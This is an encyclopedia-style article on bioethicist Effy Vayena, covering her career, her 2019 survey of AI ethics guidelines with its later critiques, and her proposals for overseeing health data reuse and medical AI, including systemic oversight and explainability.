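# Effy Vayena on AI ethics guidelines and the governance of health AI

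## Effy Vayena's career and the ideas her work starts from

Effy Vayena is a Greek and Swiss bioethicist who holds a chair at ETH Zurich. People in AI ethics know her mainly for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), which she wrote with Anna Jobin and Marcello Ienca. Companies, governments and professional associations had spent the previous few years publishing lists of principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 of these documents and found five principles that more than half of them shared. Many authors still cite the article when describing what AI ethics guidelines contain.

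The survey is atypical of her work. Vayena came to AI fairly late, from the history of medicine and questions about who may use patients' data. In March 2017, when Luterbacher (2017) profiled her for a Swiss research magazine in *Experimenting with ideas*, AI in medicine was still something she hoped to study in the long term.

### Career

Vayena trained as a historian. She completed her doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 1999 with a thesis on the Pap test, which checks cells from the cervix for early signs of cancer. The thesis traced the history of the test and the screening programmes based on it in several countries from 1928 to 1970.

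From 2000 to 2007 she worked in Geneva for the World Health Organization (WHO) as a technical officer for reproductive health. According to the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Effy Vayena*, she was in the family planning group until 2003 and in the department director's office from 2004. Luterbacher writes that her work there was on infertility in developing countries, particularly whether new reproductive technologies have a place where money for health care is short. She also travelled to Myanmar and other places to help local groups set up ethical research practices.

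She then returned to academia. European Forum Alpbach lists her as a senior researcher and the coordinator of a doctoral programme at the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics from 2007, while Luterbacher dates her decision to return to 2008. The earlier date fits better with what Vayena told Fisch (2024) in *Switzerland has a vibrant scientific research industry and a culture of innovation*, that she had gone to WHO for one year and stayed for seven.

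In 2015 the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, awarded her a professorship, which she held as assistant professor of health policy at the same university. She founded the Health Ethics and Policy Lab that year, according to GESDA's *Effy Vayena*, a biography from a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy. The lab held a conference in December 2016. The University of Zurich's *Health Ethics and Policy Lab hosts successful event on Digital Health* lists the topics as the digitisation of medicine, shared pools of data, ownership, privacy and trust.

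ETH Zurich hired her the next year as full professor of bioethics. In *18 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2017), the ETH Board, the university's governing body, cited her work on people's rights over their own genome and health data and her interest in the data that smartphone sensors gather, but did not mention AI. The Board also wanted someone to teach ethics to future medical students.

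She has since moved into university management. For about two years before 2026 she was associate vice president for digital transformation and governance, according to SNF Nostos' *Effy Vayena*, a biography written for a 2026 conference. On 1 January 2026 she succeeded Vanessa Wood as Vice President for Knowledge Transfer and Corporate Relations, an appointment announced in the ETH Board's *Effy Vayena to join the Executive Board of ETH Zurich* (2025). The job carries a seat on the executive board and covers the university's relations with companies, including those that build the kinds of technology whose oversight she studies.

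### Advisory posts

Four advisory posts matter for her work on AI and health data. At least two of them have ended.

The first is at WHO, whose Director-General appointed an expert group on AI for health in September 2019, according to the group's page. Its mandate, in WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*, was to identify ethical problems, develop principles and a framework for governance, and advise health ministries, companies and others. Vayena co-chaired it with Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics. According to the acknowledgements in ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the UN telecommunications agency's edition of the group's main guidance, two WHO officials led the work, the consultant Rohit Malpani was the lead writer, and the co-chairs gave "overall guidance" for the drafting. The co-chairs were two of the group's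 21 outside experts. The guidance is therefore WHO's, and it would be wrong to read any one sentence of it as Vayena's opinion. It is unclear whether she still co-chairs the group. The undated biography in SNF Dialogues' *Effy Vayena* puts the role in the past tense, and SNF Nostos lists it among posts she "has held".

Vayena chaired Greece's National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics from 15 April 2021 to 15 December 2023, according to the commission's *Composition*. ("Technoethics" is the commission's word for the ethics of technology.) Her vice-chair, Charalambos Tsekeris, then served as interim chair until 15 May 2026, when he became chair. Some out-of-date biographies still list Vayena as chair.

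A Greek law of February 2021 had created the commission as an advisory body to the state, replacing one that dealt only with bioethics. In an editorial that year, *The National Commission for Bioethics & Technoethics and the new challenges*, Tsekeris and Vayena (2021) wrote that the ethics of technology had to move from abstract, universal principles to the practical use of new applications. Vayena had co-authored the best-known count of such principles.

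She also sat on the Swiss COVID-19 Science Task Force, a group of scientists that advised the Swiss authorities from March 2020 to March 2022. She may have been a member for only part of that time.

The last post is with the Swiss Personalized Health Network, where Vayena chaired the advisory group on ethical, legal and social implications. The network is a national programme to make medical data usable for research, and it had a budget of 70 million Swiss francs when Luterbacher wrote about it. Her start date is uncertain. An SNF Dialogues biography written in 2021 or later still listed her as chair, but the 2026 SNF Nostos biography omits the post. The post may have ended, or the biography may just be short.

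### Principles, consent, committees and soft law

Vayena works in bioethics, which deals with questions in medicine that more data would not settle. In *Where Medicine Meets Ethics*, Pugh (2026) uses the question of how far doctors may go in experimenting on people to show why evidence alone is not enough. A trial can establish whether a drug works, but not whether anyone had the right to run the trial.

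The usual starting point is the four principles that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Respect for autonomy means letting people make their own decisions, so a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion even if she will die without it. Beneficence means doing good, as when a surgeon removes an inflamed appendix before it bursts. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, so a doctor does not give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Justice concerns who gets what, as when a health ministry decides whether to pay for fertility treatment while rural clinics lack vaccines. Vayena worked on similar questions at WHO.

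None of the four principles outranks the others, and they often conflict. In the transfusion case, beneficence supports giving the blood and autonomy supports withholding it. Most doctors and courts respect a competent adult's refusal, but they usually override parents who refuse for a young child. Critics have focused on such conflicts. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued in 1990 that the principles are little more than chapter headings, which remind people what to think about but give no method for reaching an answer. Beauchamp and Childress replied that the principles were never meant to work alone, and that people have to make them specific to a kind of case and then weigh them. That seems a fair reply, but it means the answer depends mostly on the specifying and weighing, which a bare list of principles doesn't include.

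Informed consent puts respect for autonomy into practice. A person agrees to a treatment or a study after someone has explained what will happen and what the risks are, and she must understand the explanation and be free to refuse. Before a trial of a new blood pressure drug, for example, the researcher tells each volunteer that half of them will get a dummy pill, explains the known side effects, and says that anyone can leave at any time. Doctors who use software in consultations have more to explain. *Informed consent during clinical care* (2021), a case study in WHO's guidance on AI, asks doctors to describe what data are collected, how third parties can use them and what protects the patient's privacy, and to be open about weaknesses such as bias.

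Consent matters even more in research than in treatment, because a researcher seeks knowledge and the volunteer may not benefit. The standard example of what can go wrong is the syphilis study in Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched the disease progress in about 400 Black men without telling them they had it, and withheld penicillin even after it had become the usual cure.

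Consent is not enough, because a volunteer can rarely judge whether a study is well designed or whether its risks are worth taking. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, reviews these questions before a study involving people starts. Its members read the research plan and the consent form, and they can refuse permission or ask for changes. A committee looking at the blood pressure trial might send it back because patients on the dummy pill would go untreated for too long. Committees later review progress reports and requests to amend the plan, but they make their main decision at the beginning.

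In many countries a statute now requires that review, and a hospital that skips it can end up in court. Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and codes that no court enforces. A famous example in medicine is the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, which dates from 1964. No judge will convict a doctor for breaching the Declaration itself, but journals may refuse to publish her results if she ignores it.

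An association or a UN agency can write soft law in a year or two, and soft law can apply across borders and sometimes becomes law later. The Declaration of Helsinki, for example, has called for independent committees since 1975, and Switzerland's Human Research Act has made their approval compulsory since 2014. Its weakness is that anyone can sign up to a code and then carry on as before. Nearly everything Vayena has helped to write on AI is soft law, including WHO's guidance. ITU labels its edition "informative" and keeps mandatory provisions out of it.

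### Why reused data strain the system

Consent forms and ethics committees suit research with one team, one question, a known group of volunteers and an end date. The researcher knows what is going to happen and can tell the volunteers. Most research on large collections of data isn't set up this way.

Suppose a patient agrees to let a diabetes study use her blood results and hospital record. Three years later, the hospital pools its records with those of several others. A university team searches the pooled records for early signs of kidney disease, and then a company uses them to train software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The patient agreed only to the diabetes study, and she could hardly have agreed to the later uses, since nobody had thought of them when she signed. The risks have also changed. Her consent form listed bruising from the needle, but now she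 could lose her privacy, or get a worse appointment slot if the clinic gives those to patients the software marks as unreliable.

The pooling, at least, is plausible. Fisch discussed it with Vayena using the example of the Swiss Personalized Health Network, whose first task was to give researchers access to data from the university hospitals. Vayena said this took a lot of work because every hospital records data differently.

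Hospital records are easier to oversee because hospitals have ethics committees, but much health data now comes from elsewhere. NRP 75's *Big data in health*, the page on a project Vayena led in a Swiss national research programme, notes that anyone with a smartphone can collect it and concludes that ethical guidelines and policy "have fallen behind". Vayena told Fisch that a health app's developers are often in one country and the data in another. If someone in a third country then uses the data for research, it is unclear which ethics committee should review the study, or whether any has to.

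There are three common fixes, and each has a drawback. Researchers can ask patients for consent again before every new use. This respects autonomy best, but some patients will have moved or died, and those who answer tend to differ from those who don't, which can skew the results and so harm later patients. Researchers can also remove names and other identifying details. In the United States, research on records that no longer identify anyone generally falls outside the federal rules on human subjects, so no committee has to review it. But a genome is hard to make anonymous, and it also reveals information about siblings and children who never consented. Removing names also doesn't help the patient with the bad appointment slots, because the clinic applies the finished software to her by name.

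The third repair is broad consent, in which the patient agrees in advance to many kinds of future research. Swiss university hospitals ask their patients for something like this. It costs little, and many people are happy to sign. But it falls short of informed consent, because the patient is agreeing to studies that nobody can yet describe to her and trusting other people to turn down the bad ones.

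Broad consent therefore shifts much of the burden of judging later uses from the patient to whoever reviews them, but ethics committees were set up mainly to judge a plan before the work begins. They may also lack the right expertise. A committee used to drug trials can assess side effects, but it may have no member who can tell whether a dataset leaves out most of the patients on whom a hospital will use the software. One aim of the project that NRP 75 describes was to create a tool that committees could use to assess how ready they were to review such research.

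## What the 2019 survey of AI ethics guidelines found

By the end of 2018, Google and SAP had published principles for AI, and the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had appointed expert groups. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed AI ethics guidelines to find out how far such organizations agreed, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the survey in September 2019. It is a scoping review, so they mapped what the guidelines contain and did not measure whether their advice works.

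### How the authors found and read the documents

Scholarly databases don't index ethics guidelines, so the team searched in several ways. They began with four web pages of links collected by other people, where they found 27 eligible documents. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", after logging out and deleting their cookies to reduce the effect of their search history. They checked the first 200 results for each phrase and found 28 more documents. They found another 17 through the texts and reference lists of the documents they already had. They kept watching for new publications until 23 April 2019 and found another 12, for a total of 84.

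The team included only documents that were written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, came from a public or private institution, referred to AI or something closely related in their title or description, and took an ethical position on what people should do. It left out academic papers and laws.

They then coded the texts inductively, labeling each passage with the idea it expressed rather than starting from a fixed list. One researcher coded all the texts and attached 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those labels into thirteen groups, using existing ethical theory, and merged two of the groups into others, which left eleven.

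The article isn't quite consistent about who coded the guidelines. According to the limitations section, two reviewers did the inductive coding independently, but according to the methods section, one person did the first pass. The article also doesn't report how often the two agreed, so it is hard to tell whether another pair of researchers would have found the same eleven groups.

### The eleven principles and their issuers

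| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, equality, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, harm, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
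| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

All four principles of bioethics are on the list, but autonomy, which is central to medical ethics, ranks only seventh. Avoiding harm also ranks well above doing good. The survey suggests that people may give more weight to bad things than to good ones, or that the writers of guidelines wanted to restrain developers.

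Private companies issued 19 of the documents, government agencies 18, research institutions nine, intergovernmental organisations eight, and non-profits and professional associations seven each. The United States has the most, with 21, followed by the United Kingdom with 13 and Japan with four. The European Union accounts for 19, including six from its own institutions. No African or South American country has its own document on the list. The preprint, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists 20 for the United States and 14 for the United Kingdom. The authors later reclassified one foundation's document from British to American.

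Some organisations have more than one document among the 84. The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, has three annual reports on the list, and the engineers' association IEEE has two versions of the same text. Vayena and her colleagues also surveyed a document she had co-written, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues' *AI4People* (2018), which has 13 authors, although one text in 84 can't have changed the totals much.

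### What "convergence" means

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* reports a global convergence around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. Convergence here means that more than half of the 84 documents mention the principle. Beneficence appears in 41, two fewer than the 43 required. No principle appears in all 84.

This definition looks at each principle separately and leaves open how many documents contain all five. The paper doesn't calculate that number, but its counts limit what it could be. Of the 84 documents, 11 lack transparency and 16 lack justice, so at least 57 contain both. Non-maleficence and responsibility are each missing from 24, which brings the total to 75 omissions, so at least nine documents contain all four. Privacy is missing from 37, which raises the total to 112, enough for every document to lack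 at least one principle. The counts are therefore compatible with no document containing all five.

The number of guidelines that mention all five principles is probably well above zero, since long government reports tend to cover everything. It can't be higher than 47, because only 47 mention privacy. The survey doesn't show that these organisations had signed up to a common list, though people sometimes read it that way.

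The counts also depend on how many terms each group includes. Justice and fairness includes more than a dozen terms, and dignity only one. A group with more terms can match more documents, so the grouping may explain part of the difference between the 68 documents counted for justice and fairness and the 13 for dignity.

### Where the documents disagree

Much of the article is about how people use the same words but disagree over what a principle means, why it matters, what or whom it applies to, and how to put it into practice.

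The guidelines differ on what transparency means, why it matters and how to achieve it. Some issuers mean publishing source code, others telling people that an AI system is in use, and others disclosing its limitations or who is responsible for it. Most value transparency because it could prevent harm, but some have legal reasons and a few connect it with democracy. Data protection offices and non-profits tend to propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions.

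The documents differ just as much on who is responsible for AI and who should benefit from it. Different issuers hold developers, designers or the whole industry responsible for what AI does, and they disagree on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. Companies writing about beneficence often have their customers in mind, whereas the Montréal Declaration, from a Canadian university, includes all sentient creatures.

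Principles can also conflict. The survey's example is that developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to make AI less biased, but respect for privacy and autonomy may require giving people more control over their data. If a hospital lets patients withdraw their records from research, and patients from one minority do so more often than others, software trained on the remaining records will probably work worse for that minority. The guidelines don't settle what a hospital that endorses both fairness and privacy should do.

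Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found similar differences in meaning when they interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh and Jamaica. Their interviewees tended to see privacy as belonging to groups as well as individuals, and fairness as equal access and representation more than equal outcomes. The sample was small and recruited partly for convenience, but the interviews support what the survey found about meaning. They also credit the 2019 survey with showing that fairness metrics mostly encode Western liberal assumptions. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena didn't study fairness metrics; they only warned that rich countries' dominance of the debate could lead to neglect of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

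### Where the more extreme risks went

Three of the 84 documents are well known to people who worry about extreme risks from AI. They are OpenAI's Charter, the Future of Life Institute's AI principles, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals and states could misuse AI. The first two deal partly with AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

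None of the eleven groups is specifically about this. The survey puts warnings about an arms race from OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute under non-maleficence. It also puts the Future of Life Institute's concern about cyberwarfare there, along with the *Malicious Use* report's discussion of "dual use" technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. OpenAI's commitment to avoid concentrating power is under beneficence.

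These are reasonable places to put them, but a reader who sees only the total of 60 for non-maleficence can't tell a worry about a faulty medical device from a worry about losing control of AI. Loss of control isn't among the terms that the article lists for any group.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a later review of 200 guidelines, did sort documents by the time frame of the problems they addressed. In the journal version, 2% dealt only with long-term problems, 47% only with short-term ones, and 52% with both. The last group is very mixed because it includes concerns about job losses and environmental damage as well as existential risk.

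### What the search missed

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena concede that their search may have favoured documents in English. Their list includes no documents from China. According to RealKM's *Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI*, the Beijing AI Principles came out after the team had finished its analysis, and seem consistent with the survey's eleven principles. The timing explains only that document's absence, and the team's five languages did not include Chinese.

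Jobin told Science|Business, in *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), that "the global south is missing in the landscape", which the article describes as a power imbalance in the international debate. Corrêa and colleagues, most of them based in Brazil, found a similar gap in a sample more than twice as large. Of their documents, 58 came from the United States, only seven from Latin America and one from Africa.

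According to *Worldwide AI ethics*, Africans were not silent on AI ethics. The paper points out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, and that an academic literature on AI ethics in Africa already existed. The 2019 survey excluded both kinds of text, so the shortage of African guidelines looks real but is weaker evidence about who was taking part in the debate.

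Another objection is that the survey counts mentions without weighing them. A sentence on a company's website adds as much to a total as a chapter by the European Commission's expert group. "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" doesn't claim that the most common principles are the most important, and says it remains uncertain which should take priority. Clouser and Gert's complaint about the four principles of bioethics applies here too.

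Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, studied which of the eleven principles matter most to users. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose repeatedly between two imaginary AI systems, each with four of the principles as selling points. Depending on the group, the systems would help with medical treatment, assess a loan application or teach a course. Privacy, only fifth in the 2019 survey, came first, ahead of justice and transparency. Sustainability and solidarity came last, so users seem to care as little about them as guideline writers did.

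However, the basic statistical model predicts people's choices only slightly better than a coin toss. The largest group of participants, 47%, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility, so the ranking is an average that includes many people with weak preferences.

### Later counts

Ienca and Vayena repeated the survey for a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. Their *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020) covered 116 documents, this time leaving out those of intergovernmental organisations. Transparency again appeared in the most documents, with 101, and solidarity in the fewest, with ten. The same five principles appeared in more than half of the documents, and beneficence appeared in exactly half, with 58.

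The later review used the 2019 list as one of its sources and sorted its findings into the same eleven groups, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation. It mainly adds material on human rights, which 62 of the documents explicitly aim to protect or promote, and a few issuers from countries absent in 2019, such as China, Russia and Mexico.

The report gives more definite advice than the article. Ienca and Vayena told governments that soft law should not replace binding law, and that companies in particular might promote their own codes to avoid regulation. They proposed the five common principles as priority areas for legislation, but wanted policymakers to first clarify what the words mean. That could be the hard part, since vagueness probably helped so many organisations agree.

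Corrêa and colleagues sorted their 200 guidelines into 17 principles. They grouped values differently from the earlier survey, so their six additional principles don't show that it missed six values. They combined beneficence with non-maleficence and trustworthiness with safety, and made separate groups for labour rights, children's rights, intellectual property and truthfulness, among others. Solidarity was on their initial list but not among the final 17. The number of principles depends a good deal on who is sorting and for what purpose, and WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health has only six.

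The ranking has also changed over time. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, transparency was not among the ten most common principles in documents from 2014. Accountability ranked first in 2017 and transparency in 2018, the year from which almost a third of the sample dates. Because 88% of the documents in the 2019 survey date from after 2016, its ranking partly reflects the concerns of those few years.

### Whether principles change anything

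Two months after the survey, the same journal published *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, a critique by Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford. Mittelstadt (2019) warned against celebrating agreement on principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Jobin, Ienca and Vayena would probably not object, since they had documented much of that disagreement themselves.

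Mittelstadt mainly argues that AI development differs from medicine. Doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, whereas most AI developers work for companies whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish a doctor. AI development had little of this when he wrote.

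The 2019 survey notes that soft law can have a significant practical influence on decisions. The study it cites for this is about medical practice and research, so it doesn't show that soft law will have the same influence in a software company.

Luke Munn goes further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics*, arguing that AI principles are too vague to apply and that nobody is penalized for ignoring them. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues report in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) that Munn also thinks technologists work in an "ethically empty milieu" because so few of them learn any ethics.

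Some evidence supports him. In 2018 McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave software students and professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Participants told to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics answered no differently from the rest. But guidelines can also have an effect when legislators take them up, which an experiment on individual developers can't test. Ienca and Vayena had this kind of effect in mind when they wrote for the Council of Europe.

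### From principles to tools

In *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) accept much of the criticism of ethics guidelines. They cite a count by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 guidelines. They ask whether the checklists, software toolkits and impact assessments built to put the principles into practice do any better, especially in health care.

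So many of these tools exist that the three authors reviewed other people's reviews. They searched in early 2023, screened 4,284 records and kept 17 reviews, eight of them specifically about health. They found more than 46 terms for practical tools, which the reviewers rarely defined. For example, one team used "toolkit" to mean a collection of tools, and another used it to mean a kind of tool.

Kijewski and colleagues describe four barriers to adoption:

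- Many tools take a lot of skill, time and money, which is hardest on small companies.
- Instructions are often lacking. One of the reviews found that more than 80% of toolkits came without material on how to use them in an organisation.
- Few developers of tools explain how to tell whether a tool has worked.
- Many of the people who could use the tools have never heard of them.

The third barrier seems the most serious. If nobody has tested whether a checklist makes an AI system fairer, a hospital that fills it in may be doing paperwork for no benefit. A review of reviews can't show whether the tools work, and this one also excluded reviews of tools for a single principle, such as fairness, which may be better tested.

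The three authors also found many tools for designing and developing AI but few for monitoring it once it is in use. By contrast, Papademas and colleagues examined an OECD catalogue of 938 tools and reported that guidance concentrates on the late stages, testing and monitoring. Both findings can be right, because the second comes from the 24 entries in the catalogue that are quality marks, and someone awarding a quality mark naturally looks at a finished product.

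Tools also cover some principles far better than others. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, used the eleven principles to search computer science papers for ways of measuring whether an AI system is ethical. They found 791 measures in 257 papers. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together accounted for about 90%. Responsibility and non-maleficence each appear in 60 of the 84 guidelines, but they are among the seven principles that share the remaining 10% or so.

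Some of that gap may come from labelling, since Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't always connect their measures to these principles. A paper that tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice might never use the word "non-maleficence". Still, comparing a model's error rates for men and women is much easier than measuring responsibility.

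## How health data and medical algorithms should be overseen

Vayena's proposals are more specific than most of the guidelines she surveyed. They cover who may reuse health data, who should supervise that reuse, and what the makers of medical software owe doctors and patients.

### A right to take part in science

In debates about health data, people usually bring up human rights to defend privacy. In *The Dynamics of Big Data and Human Rights*, Vayena and Tasioulas (2016) point out that there is also a human right to science, which often favours using the data. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and a 1966 UN covenant contains a similar right.

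Vayena and John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, think this right covers taking part in research as well as benefiting from it. They point out that Article 27 mentions science and the arts together when it describes participation in cultural life, so science looks like part of the culture that everyone may join. They also argue that if the right covered only the products of science, such as medicines, the right to an adequate standard of living might already include it, so participation is what it adds. In their view, a woman with no scientific training who shares her blood sugar readings with a diabetes study is exercising the right, and society has a duty to make that possible.

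Privacy and science seem to conflict whenever a researcher wants to open a hospital record. Vayena and Tasioulas argue that they usually don't:

1. A right consists of duties that other people owe, and an interest alone doesn't create one. A patient has an interest in controlling every use of her record, but she may have no right to that much control.
2. An interest creates a duty only if people can fulfil the duty without undue burden. Nobody has a duty to anonymise data perfectly if that is impossible.
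3. Other considerations can override a duty only in exceptional cases. If research regularly overrode privacy, privacy would hardly be a right.
4. People therefore have to work out the duties under both rights together, so that it is normally possible to fulfil both.
5. Technology changes what is possible and what it costs, so the duties change as well.

For hospital records, they conclude that the duties should fall mainly on those who use the data, and less on those who collect them. Researchers should do socially valuable work, share its benefits fairly and keep harmful findings away from anyone who might use them against a patient. Legislators can punish discrimination. Companies with large scientific databases may also have to open them to other researchers.

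Some patients would simply prefer that nobody looked at their records. Vayena and Tasioulas accept this as a real interest, but they think it may not create a duty to respect it if the research promises groundbreaking knowledge and the harms of being identified have been prevented or can be remedied.

The argument may only move the conflict to an earlier stage, since somebody still has to decide which burdens are undue. How Vayena and Tasioulas describe the result also matters to the patient. She may deserve compensation if researchers override her right, like a landowner whose land the state takes in wartime, but she has no such claim if her right never covered this use of her record. They expect many readers to find the comparison with land counter-intuitive, but they don't explain what is wrong with it. The introduction to a later collection of papers, *Implementing the human right to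 science in the context of health*, accepts that some disagreement about how to balance competing concerns is inevitable.

### Systemic oversight

If patients' protection depends on how people use data, someone has to keep monitoring that use. In *Health Research with Big Data*, Vayena and Blasimme (2018) propose a way to do this, which they call "systemic oversight". Alessandro Blasimme is a philosopher in Vayena's lab at ETH.

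Vayena and Blasimme think broad consent can give people an illusion of control. The problem grows as researchers link hospital records with app data and even loyalty-card purchases. More detailed consent, such as a website where patients update their choices, also means more work for patients. Some will withhold useful data and others will share too much. Vayena and Blasimme still favour this approach, but they don't expect it to be enough.

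A single ethics review at the start is also not enough, because every analysis produces new data for someone else to analyse. Some projects don't get even one review. According to *Ethics review of big data research*, research that spans several institutions and involves private companies may fall outside every committee's remit.

Vayena and Blasimme conclude that oversight should continue for as long as people use the data and have six qualities. Adaptivity and flexibility deal with uncertainty about future uses. They include monitoring and responsiveness because people reuse data for years, and reflexivity and inclusiveness because data about one person can reveal things about others.

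The article doesn't apply all six to any one case. Suppose, as before, that a company trains software on pooled hospital records to predict which patients will miss their appointments.

| Component | Definition | What it could mean for the appointment software |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Creating new forms of oversight for new kinds of data and new uses | The hospitals set up a review for software, because their procedures for drug trials don't fit it |
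| Flexibility | Treating data according to their use, whatever their source | Home addresses get the same protection as diagnoses once the company uses them to rank patients |
| Monitoring | Watching continuously for new risks to the people in the data | Every few months, someone checks whether patients from poor districts get worse appointments |
| Responsiveness | Stopping risks from turning into harm, and containing and compensating any harm that occurs | The clinic stops using the scores and offers new appointments to patients who lost out |
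| Reflexivity | Questioning the categories that researchers use and the assumptions behind earlier rules | The developers ask whether "unreliable" patients are mostly people without a car |
| Inclusiveness | Giving patients and under-represented groups a say from early on | Patients who have missed appointments help decide whether the clinic needs software or a bus service |

In this case the six components would probably catch a harm that a single review would miss, because the harm begins when the clinic uses the finished software, perhaps years after a committee approved the research.

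It is much less clear who could stop a hospital from using scheduling software that gives patients bad appointments. Vayena and Blasimme say that no specific body carries out systemic oversight, and they leave the procedures for later. An ethics committee can refuse to approve research but usually has no say in how a clinic schedules its patients. A data protection authority can act against unlawful use of data, but giving someone a bad appointment may be lawful. The hospital's managers could switch the software off, but they may be reluctant to because they bought it.

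Vayena and her colleagues concede that spreading responsibility can make it hard to trace. They propose letting the people affected change how the oversight works, which gives patients a say but doesn't settle who must pay when something goes wrong. Extending the powers of existing committees would be simpler. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* describes proposals for review boards to audit every phase of a project, from planning to publication, which would at least put someone in charge of the oversight.

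Parts of the framework already exist. For example, data access committees decide who may use some genetic collections and watch for violations, and some biobanks have citizen advisory boards. But nobody seems to have tested the six components together, say by comparing hospitals that adopted them with hospitals that didn't. Vayena and Blasimme want people to test new models of governance in practice, and say they aimed to start a discussion.

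### Duties at each stage of medical software

Later in 2018 Vayena and Blasimme turned to medical software with Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard. *Machine learning in medicine* (Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen, 2018) begins with surveys that show how wary people were of medical AI at the time. In the United Kingdom, 63% of adults were uncomfortable with using personal data to improve health care and opposed AI taking over the usual tasks of doctors and nurses. Among German medical students, 83% thought AI would improve medicine, but 56% did not expect it to make conclusive diagnoses, for instance from scans. Roughly half of decision-makers at American health care organisations expected AI to cause fatal errors.

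The authors then set out duties for three stages, the first of which is finding the data. Developers must check that they may use each dataset for their purpose, which is difficult because the law varies. The European Union's data protection regulation covers EU residents' data wherever it is processed. The main American health privacy law covers patient records but not, for example, readings from a blood sugar app.

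During development, the main duty is fairness. Training data can bias software by recording doctors' mistakes, such as the long-standing overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in African Americans, or by including too few people from some groups. Software trained mostly on data from older white men will probably make poor predictions for younger black women. Vayena and colleagues want scientific societies and regulators to write standards to address such bias, and ethics committees to check that developers follow them.

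They also suggested that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) add bias to the quality criterion in a pilot scheme for assessing software developers. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation. Software that keeps learning after approval is also hard to oversee, because no regulator can run a clinical trial for every update. The authors proposed that developers document the changes and regulators keep monitoring the product.

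Once a clinic uses the software, doctors must understand the general logic behind its advice, and developers must explain it to them. How much to tell patients may depend on the risk. The article also warns that insurers could refuse to pay for a treatment because software advises against it, which would give doctors and patients less say in the decision. It recommends outside audits and clearer rules on who is liable for mistakes.

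These duties are easier to apply than systemic oversight because most of them fall on someone in particular. But the article doesn't specify how fair a model must be. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) take up that question in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* Their team, which includes Vayena and Blasimme, based its fairness framework on the problems of building an actual clinical model. One model is a narrow base, but few ethics frameworks draw on the experience of building any.

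### The case for explainability

Transparency, a category that included explainability, appeared in 73 of the 84 guidelines in the 2019 survey, and WHO later made explainability part of one of its principles. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest argument for explainability of any work Vayena has co-written, and she was the third of its five authors. It discusses clinical decision support systems and calls a system explainable if a person can reconstruct why it made its predictions.

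People can read some simple statistical models directly, but a neural network may have millions of weights, so developers use a second method to approximate how it reaches its results. The approximation may be wrong, but it can still expose errors. For example, software for finding high-risk patients on X-rays worked well at Mount Sinai hospital in New York but badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive care patients.

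The authors found the legal rules vague on consent, the approval of medical devices and liability. They think a doctor should at least be able to tell a patient what data go into a system, what comes out, and how it learned from examples.

From the medical point of view, Vayena and her coauthors compare AI with a laboratory test. Doctors know how a blood test works in general but can't explain an individual result. They call this general understanding first-level explainability. Second-level explainability shows which factors mattered for one patient, so a doctor who disagrees with the software can check whether it relied on something irrelevant. They acknowledge that this helps mostly with systematic errors, such as bias, because random errors are much harder to spot.

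An explanation can help a patient and her doctor discuss treatment. The doctor could show her how much her smoking and blood pressure each add to her risk, and what would change if she quit.

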